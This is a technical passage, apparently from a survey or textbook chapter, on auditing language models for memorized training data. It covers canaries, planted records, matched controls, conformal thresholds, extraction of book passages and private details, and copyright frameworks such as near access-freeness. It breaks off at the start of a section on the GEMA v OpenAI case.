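An exposure of zero means that the true code ranked last. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023) explains that a canary the model has not memorized ranks in the middle on average, where exposure is about 1. Each further unit halves the probability of ranking that high by chance. The highest possible exposure depends on the number of candidates, so scores from different tests are comparable only if the tests used the same number.

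Planting canary records could also change the model the hospital wants to test. Schwarzschild and colleagues check for this by fine-tuning a second model without canaries and comparing how well the two models do the intended task.

A random code is a clean test because nothing else in the data helps the model guess it. For the same reason, it doesn't show how a model treats surnames, which are partly guessable and come with context. More realistic planted records can show this.

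### The Hubble models

*Hubble* uses random insertion in pretraining, at a scale where training hundreds of models would cost far too much. The researchers trained models with 1 or 8 billion weights on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Each model has a standard version, trained on ordinary web text, and a perturbed version, trained on the same text with book passages, invented biographies, chats and test questions added. The additions made up at most 0.08 percent of the tokens. The researchers chose at random whether each text would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Before inserting the texts, they removed documents that already contained any of them.

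This gives an evaluator two baselines. One is the standard model's performance on the same text. The other is the perturbed model's performance on the texts the researchers assigned zero copies, which differ from the planted texts only by chance.

The biographies were templates with nine details each, such as birthplace, university and email address. When an attacker already knew most of a biography, the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens revealed the missing details with close to 100 percent accuracy after 16 copies in the training data. Accuracy was much lower when the attacker knew only the name. The researchers chose names to suit each person's nationality, so a model could partly infer one from the other without having seen the biography. Accuracy on the biographies with zero copies accounts for this, which makes it a better baseline than random guessing.

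For the chats, chance is easier to calculate. The researchers gave each chat a random username and tested whether the model could link it to the personality of the person chatting. Given a username and ten possible personalities, the model chose correctly about 10 percent of the time, as expected from guessing. Given a personality and ten usernames, it was right up to 34 percent of the time for chats with 64 copies. If the model had memorized some of the usernames and guessed the rest, it had memorized about 27 percent of them. This is the best result from several models and prompts, so it probably overstates the typical leak. But the difference between the two directions shows that a poorly chosen prompt can easily miss information a model has learned.

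Membership tests also performed much better when there were more copies. For biographies in the larger model trained on 500 billion tokens, a loss-based test had an AUC of 0.54 after one copy, 0.65 after four, 0.90 after 16 and 1.00 after 64.

Models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less from the same number of copies of a text than models trained on 100 billion. The final model had also forgotten texts planted only in the first quarter of training, while texts planted only in the last quarter were easier to extract than texts spread over the whole run. A hospital's fine-tuning letters are a small dataset that the model sees at the end of its training, so both results suggest they would be easier to extract than the same letters in a pretraining corpus.

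### How many copies it takes in fine-tuning

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured this directly for fine-tuning. They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each with the text before it, to a set of 75,000 fine-tuning examples. Each appeared between 1 and 50 times. They kept another 1,000 out of training for comparison. The models learned to fill in the missing address or number, so the training rewarded storing it, unlike the discharge-letter task that Szep and colleagues used.

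The researchers fine-tuned four models with about 1 to 2 billion weights using LoRA, and ran each experiment with three random seeds. They also tested two protections: differentially private training with $\varepsilon = 5$, and clipping alone, which caps each example's effect on a training step but adds no noise. The table shows the smallest tested number of copies at which the model output at least half of the private details.

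| Model | No protection | Clipping | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 50 | Never |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 20 | Never |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 50 | Never |
| VaultGemma 1B | Never | Never | Never |

Without protection, the Llama model revealed 16 percent of the details that appeared 5 times, 64 percent of those that appeared 10 times and 95 percent of those that appeared 20 times. VaultGemma, which Google pretrained with differential privacy, still revealed 46 percent of the details that appeared 50 times, so private pretraining does not protect data added later.

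Different details appeared at each frequency, which could have distorted the comparison. Noor and colleagues therefore took 50 details and fine-tuned Gemma 2 with 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 copies of each. The extraction rates were 0, 36, 90, 95 and 98 percent, respectively. The result at one copy is also a useful control, because the model would have produced some of the details there too if it could have guessed them from general patterns or from the prompt.

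Exposure was a poor predictor of which planted details would be extracted. Its AUC was 0.689, and that of the window-based membership test by Chen and colleagues was 0.544, close to chance. One reason for exposure's weak result may be that the comparison details came from different texts, so a detail's rank also reflects how predictable it was to begin with. Trying to extract a phone number is a better test of whether a model will reveal it than either score.

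With differential privacy, none of the 9,600 extraction attempts succeeded, and neither did sampling ten outputs for each detail. The formal guarantee can't explain this result for details repeated many times, because it covers a single example. For 50 copies, the exponent in its bound grows from 5 to 250, which makes the bound too loose to rule anything out. The only evidence at 50 copies is therefore the experiment, with 240 attempts per model. Even if these attempts were independent, the true rate for one model could be slightly above 1 percent.

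The protected models had also learned less in general. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the Llama model's accuracy was 81 percent with clipping and 47 percent with differential privacy. VaultGemma's fell from 64 to 32 percent, about what guessing among the test's three possible answers would give. Some of the protection may come from weaker learning, and a hospital would have to check whether such a model is still useful for drafting letters.

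### Correcting a score with planted test questions

Planted records can also help correct a test score inflated by leaked questions. Suppose a model does well on a set of biology questions, but some of them were in its training data. The evaluator wants to know what the score would have been without the leak. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers plant some test questions at known rates and use them to learn how the model responds to leaked questions.

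For each question $i$, let $y_i$ be 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it did not. The evaluator estimates the probability $c_i$ that the question leaked and the probability $r_i$ that the model would have answered it correctly without the leak. The corrected score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[c_i\, r_i + (1-c_i)\, y_i\big]$$

A correctly answered question counts for 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46 points if it has a 90 percent chance of having leaked and the model would have had a 40 percent chance of getting it right without the leak. A membership test, with its scores converted to probabilities using the planted questions, supplies the probability of a leak, $c_i$. A second language model helps to estimate the chance of a correct answer without a leak, $r_i$, by indicating how hard the question is.

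Wei and colleagues tested the method on the Hubble models, whose standard versions provide the true score without leaks. They simulated 500-question tests from MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, with 30 percent of the questions leaked. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

| Leaked questions | Error without correction | Error with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 2.3 |
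| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 1.8 |
| Easy ones, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 11.2 |
| Medium ones, 64 or 256 copies | 10.3 | 2.0 |
| Hard ones, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 15.4 |

The correction works very well when many copies of random questions have leaked. When only easy questions have leaked, it makes the score less accurate, because it takes away points for questions the model would have answered correctly anyway. When the hard questions have leaked, it removes only about half of the error. An evaluator who doesn't know which kind of question leaked can't be sure that the corrected score is more accurate than the original.

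These results used about 4,000 questions for calibration. A simpler version of the method only gives less weight to questions that probably leaked, and about 10 planted questions are enough to calibrate it. With the full calibration set, the simpler version's error on heavily copied random questions was 6.4 points, about half the uncorrected error. Planted Wikipedia passages worked nearly as well as planted test questions, so a developer would not have to plant items from every test in advance.

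The errors would probably be larger in practice. The simulations took the answers to unleaked questions from the standard model, which removed the random differences between two training runs. They also covered only exact copies, while real leaks often involve rewording. The method can't correct the scores of existing models, because the developer has to plant the questions before training.

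## Matched text the model never saw

Planting records works only for someone who controls the training. An evaluator who has only the finished model can instead run the same extraction procedure on comparable text that the model never trained on, as a negative control. The model can't have memorized this text, so any success on it is a false positive.

The simplest demonstration uses a prompt that supplies a passage and asks the model to repeat it. Cooper and colleagues tried this on OLMo 2, which exactly repeated 70.1 percent of 3,000 Wikipedia openings from its training data and 70.6 percent of 3,000 openings from articles written after that data ended. Without the second rate, the first could be mistaken for massive memorization. The first paper on extracting training data from language models excluded such prompts. A control of unseen text makes that unnecessary, because anything that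 makes all text easier to reproduce raises both rates.

The same problem can be harder to spot. *Rethinking LLM Memorization Through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) counts a text as memorized if a computer search finds a shorter prompt that makes the model produce it. Using a slightly loosened version of this test on Llama 2, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt for a famous 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after Llama 2's training ended. Llama 2 may well have memorized the Gretzky line, but passing this test doesn't show it.

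The method's inventors ran controls on random strings and news sentences, although their claims were about famous quotations. They also ran the controls on different models from the ones in their main results. A control is only useful if it resembles the text in question and goes through the same procedure.

### Measuring a passage without generating it

Extraction tests usually check whether greedy decoding reproduces a passage, which gives only a yes or a no. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) instead calculated the probability that a model would reproduce it. They split a 100-token passage into a 50-token prefix, which they gave to the model, and a 50-token suffix. The suffix's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, as it was for the surname "Lindner". A single run of the passage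 through the model gives all 50 probabilities, so the evaluator doesn't have to generate any text. They assumed a common form of sampling that chooses only among the 40 most probable tokens at each step, so a suffix that needs any other token has a probability of exactly zero.

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the first Llama models has a 14.3 percent probability of continuing a passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly. Greedy decoding misses the exact text because taking the most probable token at every step leads to slightly different wording. Counting that wording and one other near-copy as well raises the probability to at least 36 percent.

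In the 2025 study of books, Cooper and colleagues counted a suffix as extracted if the model's probability of generating it was at least 0.1 percent, or 1 in 1,000. For a 50-token suffix to reach that threshold, the model has to give each correct token a probability of about 87 percent on average.

### Two hundred books

The researchers tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books circulated through file sharing. They chose half of the 200 at random. The other half included popular titles, obscure ones and books by authors who were suing Meta over its training data. For each book, they started a new 100-token passage every 10 characters, which gives about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They calculated coverage, the share of the book's characters that fall inside at least one suffix whose probability is above a chosen threshold.

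The table shows coverage for the first Harry Potter novel and for *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued. All three models had trained on Books3.

| Model | Book | Probability at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Sandman Slim | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
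| Llama 1 65B | Sandman Slim | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | Sandman Slim | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

A book's presence in the training data is therefore weak evidence of how much of it a model memorized. An average would have hidden the difference, since Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6 percent of random passages from Books3. High coverage also doesn't mean the model can recite a book from start to finish, because each test supplies the true text before the suffix. Llama 3.1 70B did, however, produce nearly the whole Harry Potter book when prompted with the first few words of chapter one.

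To check that the procedure wasn't picking up predictable prose, they first ran it on Phi 4, a model whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. They gave the model prefixes of up to 800 tokens from *We Were Eight Years in Power*, a book of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates. Only four short stretches of the book passed the threshold, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention, both of which Coates quotes.

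These hits probably reflect real memorization. The quotations appear all over the internet, so Phi 4 very likely memorized them without ever seeing Coates's book. A hit can therefore show real memorization and still be bad evidence that a particular document was in the training data. Explaining hits away like this is risky, because a control can never fail if researchers reclassify every inconvenient result as hidden training data. The explanation is convincing here because these hits were all widely copied quotations, and none came from Coates's own prose.

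The other control used Llama models and four books published in 2025, after the models' training data ended. In *Great Big Beautiful Life*, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations passed the 0.1 percent threshold. Every other suffix had a probability below 10⁻¹⁵, a trillionth of that threshold. The threshold is therefore very conservative and must miss a lot of memorized text, but these controls alone don't show how far an evaluator could safely lower it.

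### Choosing the threshold from the controls

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), Cooper and colleagues let the control texts set the threshold. The evaluator scores $N$ control texts $W_1,\dots,W_N$, usually by the probability of the suffix, and then scores the text in question, $s$, in the same way. The conformal p-value is

$$\hat p(s) = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that score at least as high as } s}{N+1}$$

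Suppose the hospital held back 19 letters at random before fine-tuning. The evaluator computes the probability of a 50-token passage from each, and the three highest are 2 × 10⁻⁹, 6 × 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁴. Here are the results for three letters that may have been in the training data:

| Letter | Probability of the passage | Controls at least as high | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 |
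| B | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 | 2/20 = 0.10 |
| C | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3 | 4/20 = 0.20 |

If letter A was not in the training data and the evaluator picked it in the same way as the controls, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of coming first. An evaluator who claims memorization only when the p-value is 0.05 or less will therefore be wrong about at most 5 percent of unseen letters. The calculation uses only ranks, so it doesn't matter how the scores are distributed.

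A small set of controls can't support a strong claim. Letter A would get the same p-value of 0.05 even if its probability were 0.9. To claim a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the evaluator needs at least 999 controls. LiRA estimates smaller probabilities than its number of reference models would otherwise allow by fitting a normal curve and reading them off the tail, so the estimates are only as good as the curve's fit.

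### What makes a control matched

Controls must match the text being tested in type of source, format and length, and the evaluator must select them by the same rule. The evaluator must run them through the same model with the same kind of prompt, decoding and scoring. The model must not have trained on them or on near-copies of them.

Mistakes in matching can lead an evaluator to overstate or understate memorization. Suppose the hospital fine-tunes on orthopedic letters and uses psychiatric letters as controls. Psychiatric letters are probably less formulaic, so their scores are lower, the threshold is too low, and ordinary orthopedic letters look memorized. If some controls were also in the training data, the threshold is too high and the evaluator misses real memorization. Researchers generally consider the second mistake less serious because they would rather understate memorization than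 overstate it.

A hospital can match its controls almost perfectly by holding back letters from training at random. Outsiders usually have to rely on dates, and text written after the training cutoff differs from the training text in other ways besides being unseen. Das and colleagues showed that a program can easily separate old Wikipedia pages from new ones without querying any model. Sometimes no matched text exists. For example, there are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so an evaluator would have to use other mysteries as controls and say so.

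### What the guarantee leaves out

The test limits only false positives. A letter that scores below the threshold may still be in the model's weights, and a different prompt might lead the model to produce it.

The stated rate is also an average over all the sets of controls the evaluator might have drawn. With 5,000 controls and a stated rate of about 0.1 percent, the true rate for the threshold from a single set is above the stated one 44 percent of the time. But 95 percent of the time it is below 0.18 percent, so this matters little in practice.

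False claims add up when an evaluator tests many texts. At a false-claim rate of 0.1 percent, an evaluator who tests 5,000 unseen letters should expect about five false claims. Keeping the chance of even one to 0.1 percent would take about five million controls. Less demanding methods limit the share of claims that are false, but Cooper and colleagues did not test them.

The guarantee also fails if the evaluator picks a letter because it already looks suspicious. Suppose Mr Lindner's letter includes a standard leaflet on wound care. A model could easily predict the leaflet without having seen his letter, so the test might flag the letter in every model trained without it. The average false-positive rate could still be one in 1,000 if such letters are rare. Zhang and colleagues found the same gap in membership tests.

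Finally, the test covers all of a model's training, so if Mr Lindner's letter passes, the model may have learned its contents before fine-tuning. To find out what fine-tuning added, the hospital has to run the same test on the base model with the same controls.

### Why length matters

Suppose a model gives each token of an ordinary passage a probability of 0.5 and each token of a memorized one 0.95. The memorized passage is then about 600 times as probable as the ordinary one over 10 tokens, and nearly 10¹⁴ times as probable over 50. Longer passages are harder to reproduce, but they separate memorized text from predictable text much better.

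The Wikipedia results follow this pattern. Cooper and colleagues compared 5,000 passages from articles dated between January 2021 and December 2023, which were in OLMo 2's training data, with 5,000 from articles dated 2024. Each prompt was 50 tokens long. The first two rows of the table use greedy decoding, and the other two use the probability of the suffix.

| | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
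|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced exactly | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False positive rate from the controls | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability needed for a false positive rate of 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above that probability, minus the false positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

For 50-token suffixes, the false positive rate is about 5 percent of the rate for training text, compared with 24 percent for 10-token suffixes. Even the 5 percent is too high, because it comes from a single control passage that turned out to contain text from before the cutoff. By raw count, OLMo 2 appears to have memorized ten times as many short suffixes as long ones. But with the false positive rate fixed at 0.1 percent, there is good evidence of memorization for two and a half times as many long suffixes as short ones. The model has to give a 10-token suffix a probability close to 1 before it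 stands out from the controls, while a 50-token suffix stands out at a probability of about one in 100,000.

Greedy decoding predicted a single token correctly 65 percent of the time on training text and 58 percent on the controls. At three tokens, about the length of a surname, the false positive rate was still around 22 percent. Surnames are harder to guess than the average three tokens of Wikipedia, but an evaluator can't make them longer, so a test on names depends heavily on its controls. Cooper and colleagues criticize several studies for counting short matches without a control, including *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which examines fine-tuning and book recall and counts runs of five words.

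The 2.64 percent figure could be too high or too low. If the 2024 articles are about newer subjects that are harder for the model to predict, the threshold is too low and the figure too high. But 12 of the 5,000 controls contained older text, which could make the figure too low. At the strictest threshold, where the text must score higher than every control, removing those 12 raised the estimate from 0.44 to 3.06 percent. An evaluator should therefore read the highest-scoring controls before trusting a very strict threshold.

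Requiring an exact match also misses some memorization. In the 2026 paper on near-exact copies, Cooper and colleagues counted 1.42 percent of Wikipedia passages as extractable from OLMo 2 word for word, and 2.57 percent when they allowed small differences. Allowing differences also makes the controls easier to reproduce, so the evaluator has to set a new threshold for the looser test.

### Passages nobody could sample

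A copyright owner usually wants to know about one book, not the average over many texts. Cooper and colleagues therefore matched each of four books from Books3 with a newer book by the same author, published after Llama 3.1's training cutoff. They scored every passage in both books of each pair. The threshold for each pair is the highest score of any passage in the newer book, rounded up to the next power of ten.

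Before setting it, they removed passages in which the newer book quotes older text. For instance, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a *Hunger Games* novel, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was certainly in Llama 3.1's training data. They used an AI model to search for the sources of high-scoring passages, and a person checked each passage before removing it.

| Book in the training data | Newer book | Threshold | Share of the book above it | Share at least 100,000 times above it |
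|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Da Vinci Code | The Secret of Secrets | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| The Hunger Games | Sunrise on the Reaping | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| We Were Eight Years in Power | The Message | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| Killer Instinct | The Oligarch's Daughter | 10⁻²⁴ | Almost none | Almost none |

These figures are for Llama 3.1 70B. Even a probability as small as 10⁻²⁷ can be evidence, because over 50 tokens it means that the model gives the right token a probability of about 29 percent on average, which is quite high for a novel. Apart from the quotations, no passage in *Sunrise on the Reaping* had a higher probability. A passage from *The Hunger Games* with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ is at least ten million times as probable as the most predictable passage in a similar book by the same author, and memorization is the most likely reason.

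The evaluator can measure such a probability without seeing the model write the passage. Someone would need about 3 × 10²¹ tries to have a 95 percent chance of getting a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹. At 1,000 tries a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose to call a text extractable only if it passes the threshold and the model would also almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of tries. With a limit of 100,000 tries, 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable word for word, compared with the 68.5 percent that passes the threshold.

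The two figures serve different purposes. The number of tries matters when a hospital wants to know whether an outsider could get a letter out of its model. To find out whether the letter left any trace in the weights, the hospital can count passages that nobody would ever sample.

The book thresholds have no guaranteed false positive rate. Neighboring passages share most of their text, so they aren't independent samples, and each threshold depends on the single most predictable passage in one other book. If *The Da Vinci Code* has more stock phrases than *The Secret of Secrets*, some of it would pass the threshold without memorization. The last column of the table is safer for this reason, and its figures are not much lower. The result for *Killer Instinct* is also reassuring, because only one of its passages beat the control, although the book was in the training data. However, the researchers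 removed quotations only from the newer books, so the figure for Coates's essays still includes Bible verses and speeches that Llama could have learned elsewhere.

### Completing text that researchers removed

All of these tests treat unseen text as text the model can't have memorized. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* challenges the usual way of deciding which text is unseen. Researchers usually count a passage as part of the training data if it shares a run of tokens of some chosen length with that data.

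The researchers trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and collected the cases in which it produced the next 25 exactly. Their main model, with 1.6 billion weights, did so in 151,598 cases. They then deleted every exact copy of these 50-token passages from the data and trained a new model, which still completed about 40 percent of them.

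They repeated the experiment with a much stricter filter, which deleted any 50-token stretch that shared at least five consecutive tokens with one of the passages. This removed about 31 percent of the training text, but a model trained on the rest still completed about 1 percent of the passages. Most of the passages it completed followed a simple pattern, such as counting in Roman numerals.

Many of the texts that passed the weaker filter came from templates. One website, for example, has the same questions about family origins and coats of arms on its pages for the English Ragsdale family and the Irish McSweeney family. A model trained on hundreds of these pages can complete one that wasn't in its training data, because the prompt supplies the surname. The researchers picked a few of the texts at random, searched the training data for similar text, and found near-copies of each one.

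They conclude that matching runs of tokens is a poor way to define what a model trained on, and that under this definition, completing a passage doesn't prove the passage was in the training data. They also warn that deleting a text and retraining, often treated as the best way to make a model forget, may not stop the model from producing it.

Cooper and colleagues reply that a model that has seen a near-copy of a passage has seen its content. They count a passage as unseen only if nothing in the training data is within a chosen number of edits of it. By that definition, most of the surviving passages were in the training data, and completing them is ordinary memorization. They add that the evidence from extraction always depends on the procedure and its controls, so the failure of one test doesn't discredit another that uses proper controls.

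The two papers agree that near-copies explain most of the completions, but they differ over what should count as the same text. The answer depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Near-copies should count if the question is whether a model absorbed a famous speech from somewhere, but not if Mr Lindner asks whether the hospital used his letter. Two discharge letters can differ only in the patient's surname, which may be three tokens long. An evaluator who treats passages within five edits of each other as the same could therefore count his letter as training data when the model had seen only another patient's.

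The choice also affects the controls. Suppose a website publishes a new surname page that was not in the training data. If the evaluator discards it as a near-copy of the old ones, the remaining controls are less predictable, the threshold falls, and the old pages look memorized. If the evaluator keeps it, the model completes old and new pages equally well, and the test shows no memorization. Keeping such controls seems right when the question is about one person's record, because the model could have filled in the template without the record. The hospital should keep held-out letters that follow the same template as the trained ones, and discard only those that repeat Mr Lindner's own details.

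The results of a further experiment in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* are harder to explain by near-copies. The researchers took recent texts that the models had almost certainly never seen, such as part of a news article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and created up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. In one method, they replaced many tokens with random ones, at different places in each version. They then fine-tuned small models on the damaged versions alone.

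Even a model with 0.5 billion weights learned to complete a text verbatim from versions in which half the tokens were random. Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case also worked well, since it changes almost all the tokens. Cutting the text into 25-token pieces and surrounding them with random tokens mostly failed. With half its tokens replaced, no single version would count as a near-copy under a tolerance of five edits, but together the versions contained the whole text.

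The researchers built these datasets deliberately and could not reproduce the effect with natural text. But a hospital might have several copies of one letter, and a masking tool might have removed different words from each. A search of the fine-tuning data for the original letter would then find nothing, although the model could have learned it from the masked copies.

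## The model without access to the work in copyright

If one song resembles an earlier one, a court may have to decide whether the second songwriter could have written it without hearing the earlier song. For a language model, the equivalent question is what it would have written if the earlier song had not been in its training data.

### Access, similarity and independent creation

In the United States, creating a work similar to a copyrighted one is infringement only if the creator copied it. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) quotes the Supreme Court's example of two poets who, unaware of each other, compose identical poems. Neither poet copied, so each can hold a copyright, and independent creation is a defense however similar the works are.

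Copyright plaintiffs rarely have a witness to the copying, so they usually prove it indirectly. They show that the defendant had access to the work, meaning a reasonable opportunity to see or hear it, and that the two works are alike. Lawyers call a similarity probative if it suggests copying, as when a map repeats another map's invented street. They call a similarity striking if independent creation is hardly believable, and a plaintiff who shows this may not need separate proof of access. The works must also be substantially similar, meaning the defendant took enough of what copyright protects. Copyright protects the way an author expresses ideas, but not the ideas themselves. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) gives the example of a cookbook, whose text and pictures can be in copyright although its method of cooking a dish cannot.

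German courts also accept independent creation, which they call *Doppelschöpfung* (double creation), but they may compare works differently. In the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, the test is whether an ordinary audience would find the works similar in their "total concept and feel". In a ruling on song lyrics, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), Munich's regional court (LG München I) looked for creative elements of the original that were still recognizable in the output, and held that the overall impression is not decisive.

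A developer who trains a model on a novel has clearly had access to it. The baseline must therefore be a model that was not trained on the novel at any stage, which often rules out the base model.

### Near access-freeness

Vyas and colleagues turned the legal idea into a mathematical condition. For each copyrighted work $C$ in the training data, they take a "safe" model that trained without it. A model $p$ is $k$-near access-free if, for every prompt $x$, every such work $C$ and every possible output $y$,

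$$p(y \mid x) \le 2^{k} \cdot \text{safe}_C(y \mid x)$$

No output can then be more than $2^k$ times as probable as it would be from the safe model. The same limit applies to the total probability of all outputs substantially similar to $C$, because it applies to each of them.

Suppose the safe model would continue one prompt with a certain 50-token passage from a novel with probability 10⁻¹⁵, and another with the name "Lindner" with probability 0.002. The table shows the highest probability the real model could give each continuation.

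| $k$ | Largest allowed ratio | Passage | "Lindner" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.004 |
| 5 | 32 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.064 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10⁻¹² | No limit |
| 50 | About 10¹⁵ | No limit | No limit |

Setting $k = 10$ protects the passage very well but does not protect the name at all. Vyas and colleagues likewise note that leaking a few bits of information about a patient can be a serious breach of privacy, while copying a few bits of a novel is unlikely to infringe its copyright. Their condition also covers only what the model writes. As long as the outputs stay within the limit, the weights could contain the entire training set, which differential privacy would rule out.

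Training a safe model for every work would be far too expensive, so they split the data into two halves, with each work in only one of them, and train a model on each half. For any work, the model trained on the other half is the safe one. They then combine the two models by giving each output the lower of its two probabilities and rescaling so that the total is 1. Here is a version of their example, in which each model has memorized one poem:

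| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Lower of the two | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem A | 0.5 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Poem B | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.5 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| All other text | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The lower probabilities add up to about one half, so rescaling doubles them, and $k$ is 1. Each of the original models outputs a poem half the time, while the combined model almost never does. A second method keeps a model trained on all the data and discards any output that is much more probable under that model than under a safe one.

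### Objections to the guarantee

The guarantee protects a work only if the safe model is unlikely to reproduce it. Suppose the chorus of a hit song appears on so many websites that both halves of the data contain it, and both models write it half the time. The lower of the two probabilities is also one half. If the models agree on everything else too, the combined model will write the chorus half the time and still have a $k$ of 0, the best possible score. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that developers must keep works with shared content in the same half of the data. This is hard to ensure, since even the new novels that Cooper and colleagues used as controls contained older quotations.

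Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, whom Cohen quotes, also object that a defendant who copied a work cannot escape liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Cohen agrees that near access-freeness would fail as a defense for this reason, since the real model did have access to the work. Any protection it gives comes from making similar outputs less likely.

Small leaks can also add up, because the condition limits the answer to each prompt separately. Cohen proved that a model can satisfy it for any $k$ above zero and still let a user recover all of its training data. The proof uses a contrived model that answers each numbered prompt with a 0 or a 1, and a safe model that answers at random. With $k = 0.1$, the model can answer 1 with probability 0.536 if the training data have a 1 at that position, and 0.464 if they have a 0. One answer reveals almost nothing,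 but the majority of about 1,000 answers gives the right digit 99 percent of the time, and the user can repeat this for every digit.

No developer would build that model, but there is also some experimental evidence. Cohen describes an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on an image generator with a version of this protection. When they used a picture's original caption as the prompt, the generator copied the picture in 0.40 percent of single tries. Choosing the closest image from repeated tries raised the rate to 13.64 percent. With prompts optimized for the attack, the two rates were 8.52 and 77.36 percent. Cohen thinks the single-try rates matter more, because someone who can choose the closest image already knows the picture. The tested protection differed from the published method, so the results are not conclusive.

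A single prompt can be enough to make the combined model output a work, even if the prompt contains none of the author's words. Cohen imagines a training method that files each work under a description of its ideas. Given the description, the model that trained on the work outputs it with certainty. The model that didn't train on it spreads its probability over many texts and gives this one, say, 10⁻¹⁵. No other text has a probability above zero under both models, so after rescaling, the combined model outputs the work every time. This doesn't contradict the theorem about the combined model, because $k$ can depend on the prompt, and here it is about 50.

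A user may paste the work into the prompt and ask the model to repeat it. A safe model would repeat it too, so the condition does not prevent this copying. Vyas and colleagues find this reasonable and compare it to pasting a text into a word processor, where nobody would blame the software for the copy.

### Cohen's clean room

Cohen's own proposal includes the user in the comparison. It is named after clean-room design, a reverse-engineering practice in which a company describes a rival's product to a team that has never seen it. Any resemblance between the team's version and the original is therefore not the result of copying.

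In Cohen's version, the user works with a model whose training data exclude a given work and everything derived from it. The user is $\beta$-blameless if, whichever work is left out, the probability that their finished text is substantially similar to that work, or to any other work the data gave no access to, is at most $\beta$. A training method is $(\kappa, \beta)$-clean if every $\beta$-blameless user has a probability of at most $\kappa$ of copying anything when using the real model.

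The finished text can draw on any number of prompts, so the definition covers leaks that accumulate across them. It also covers users who know a work's ideas, and under mild assumptions it rules out the training method that stores works so that they can be retrieved by description. It doesn't protect someone who pastes in a poem and asks for it back, because they would have copied the poem in the clean room too.

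Cohen proved that differentially private training satisfies the definition if the dataset is "golden", meaning that no more than one item in it derives from any given copyrighted work. Leaving out some small terms, the limit is

$$\kappa \approx e^{\varepsilon} N \beta$$

where $N$ is the number of copyrighted works to which the dataset gives access. With $\varepsilon = 5$ and 10,000 works, a user whose $\beta$ is one in a billion has at most about a 0.15 percent chance of copying. If $\beta$ is one in a million, the formula gives a number above 1, which is no limit at all. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user could achieve one or the other of these values, but admits to having no good argument for it beyond the fact that people manage to avoid copying every day.

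Cohen considers a golden dataset hopeless for pretraining but feasible, though expensive, for fine-tuning on tens of thousands of items. Fine-tuning on such a dataset would not remove what the base model had already memorized, so a publisher could do it privately and still end up with a model that reproduces someone else's novel.

Nobody, not even the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen therefore suggests a simpler rule for who should pay when copying occurs. The provider would pay if the copied work appears too often in the training data, which experts for both sides could examine to establish this.

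### How the Munich court ruled out chance

In GEMA v OpenAI, decided on November 11, 2025, a German music rights society sued over the lyrics of nine songs. OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics were in the training data of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the parties argued about where the outputs came from.

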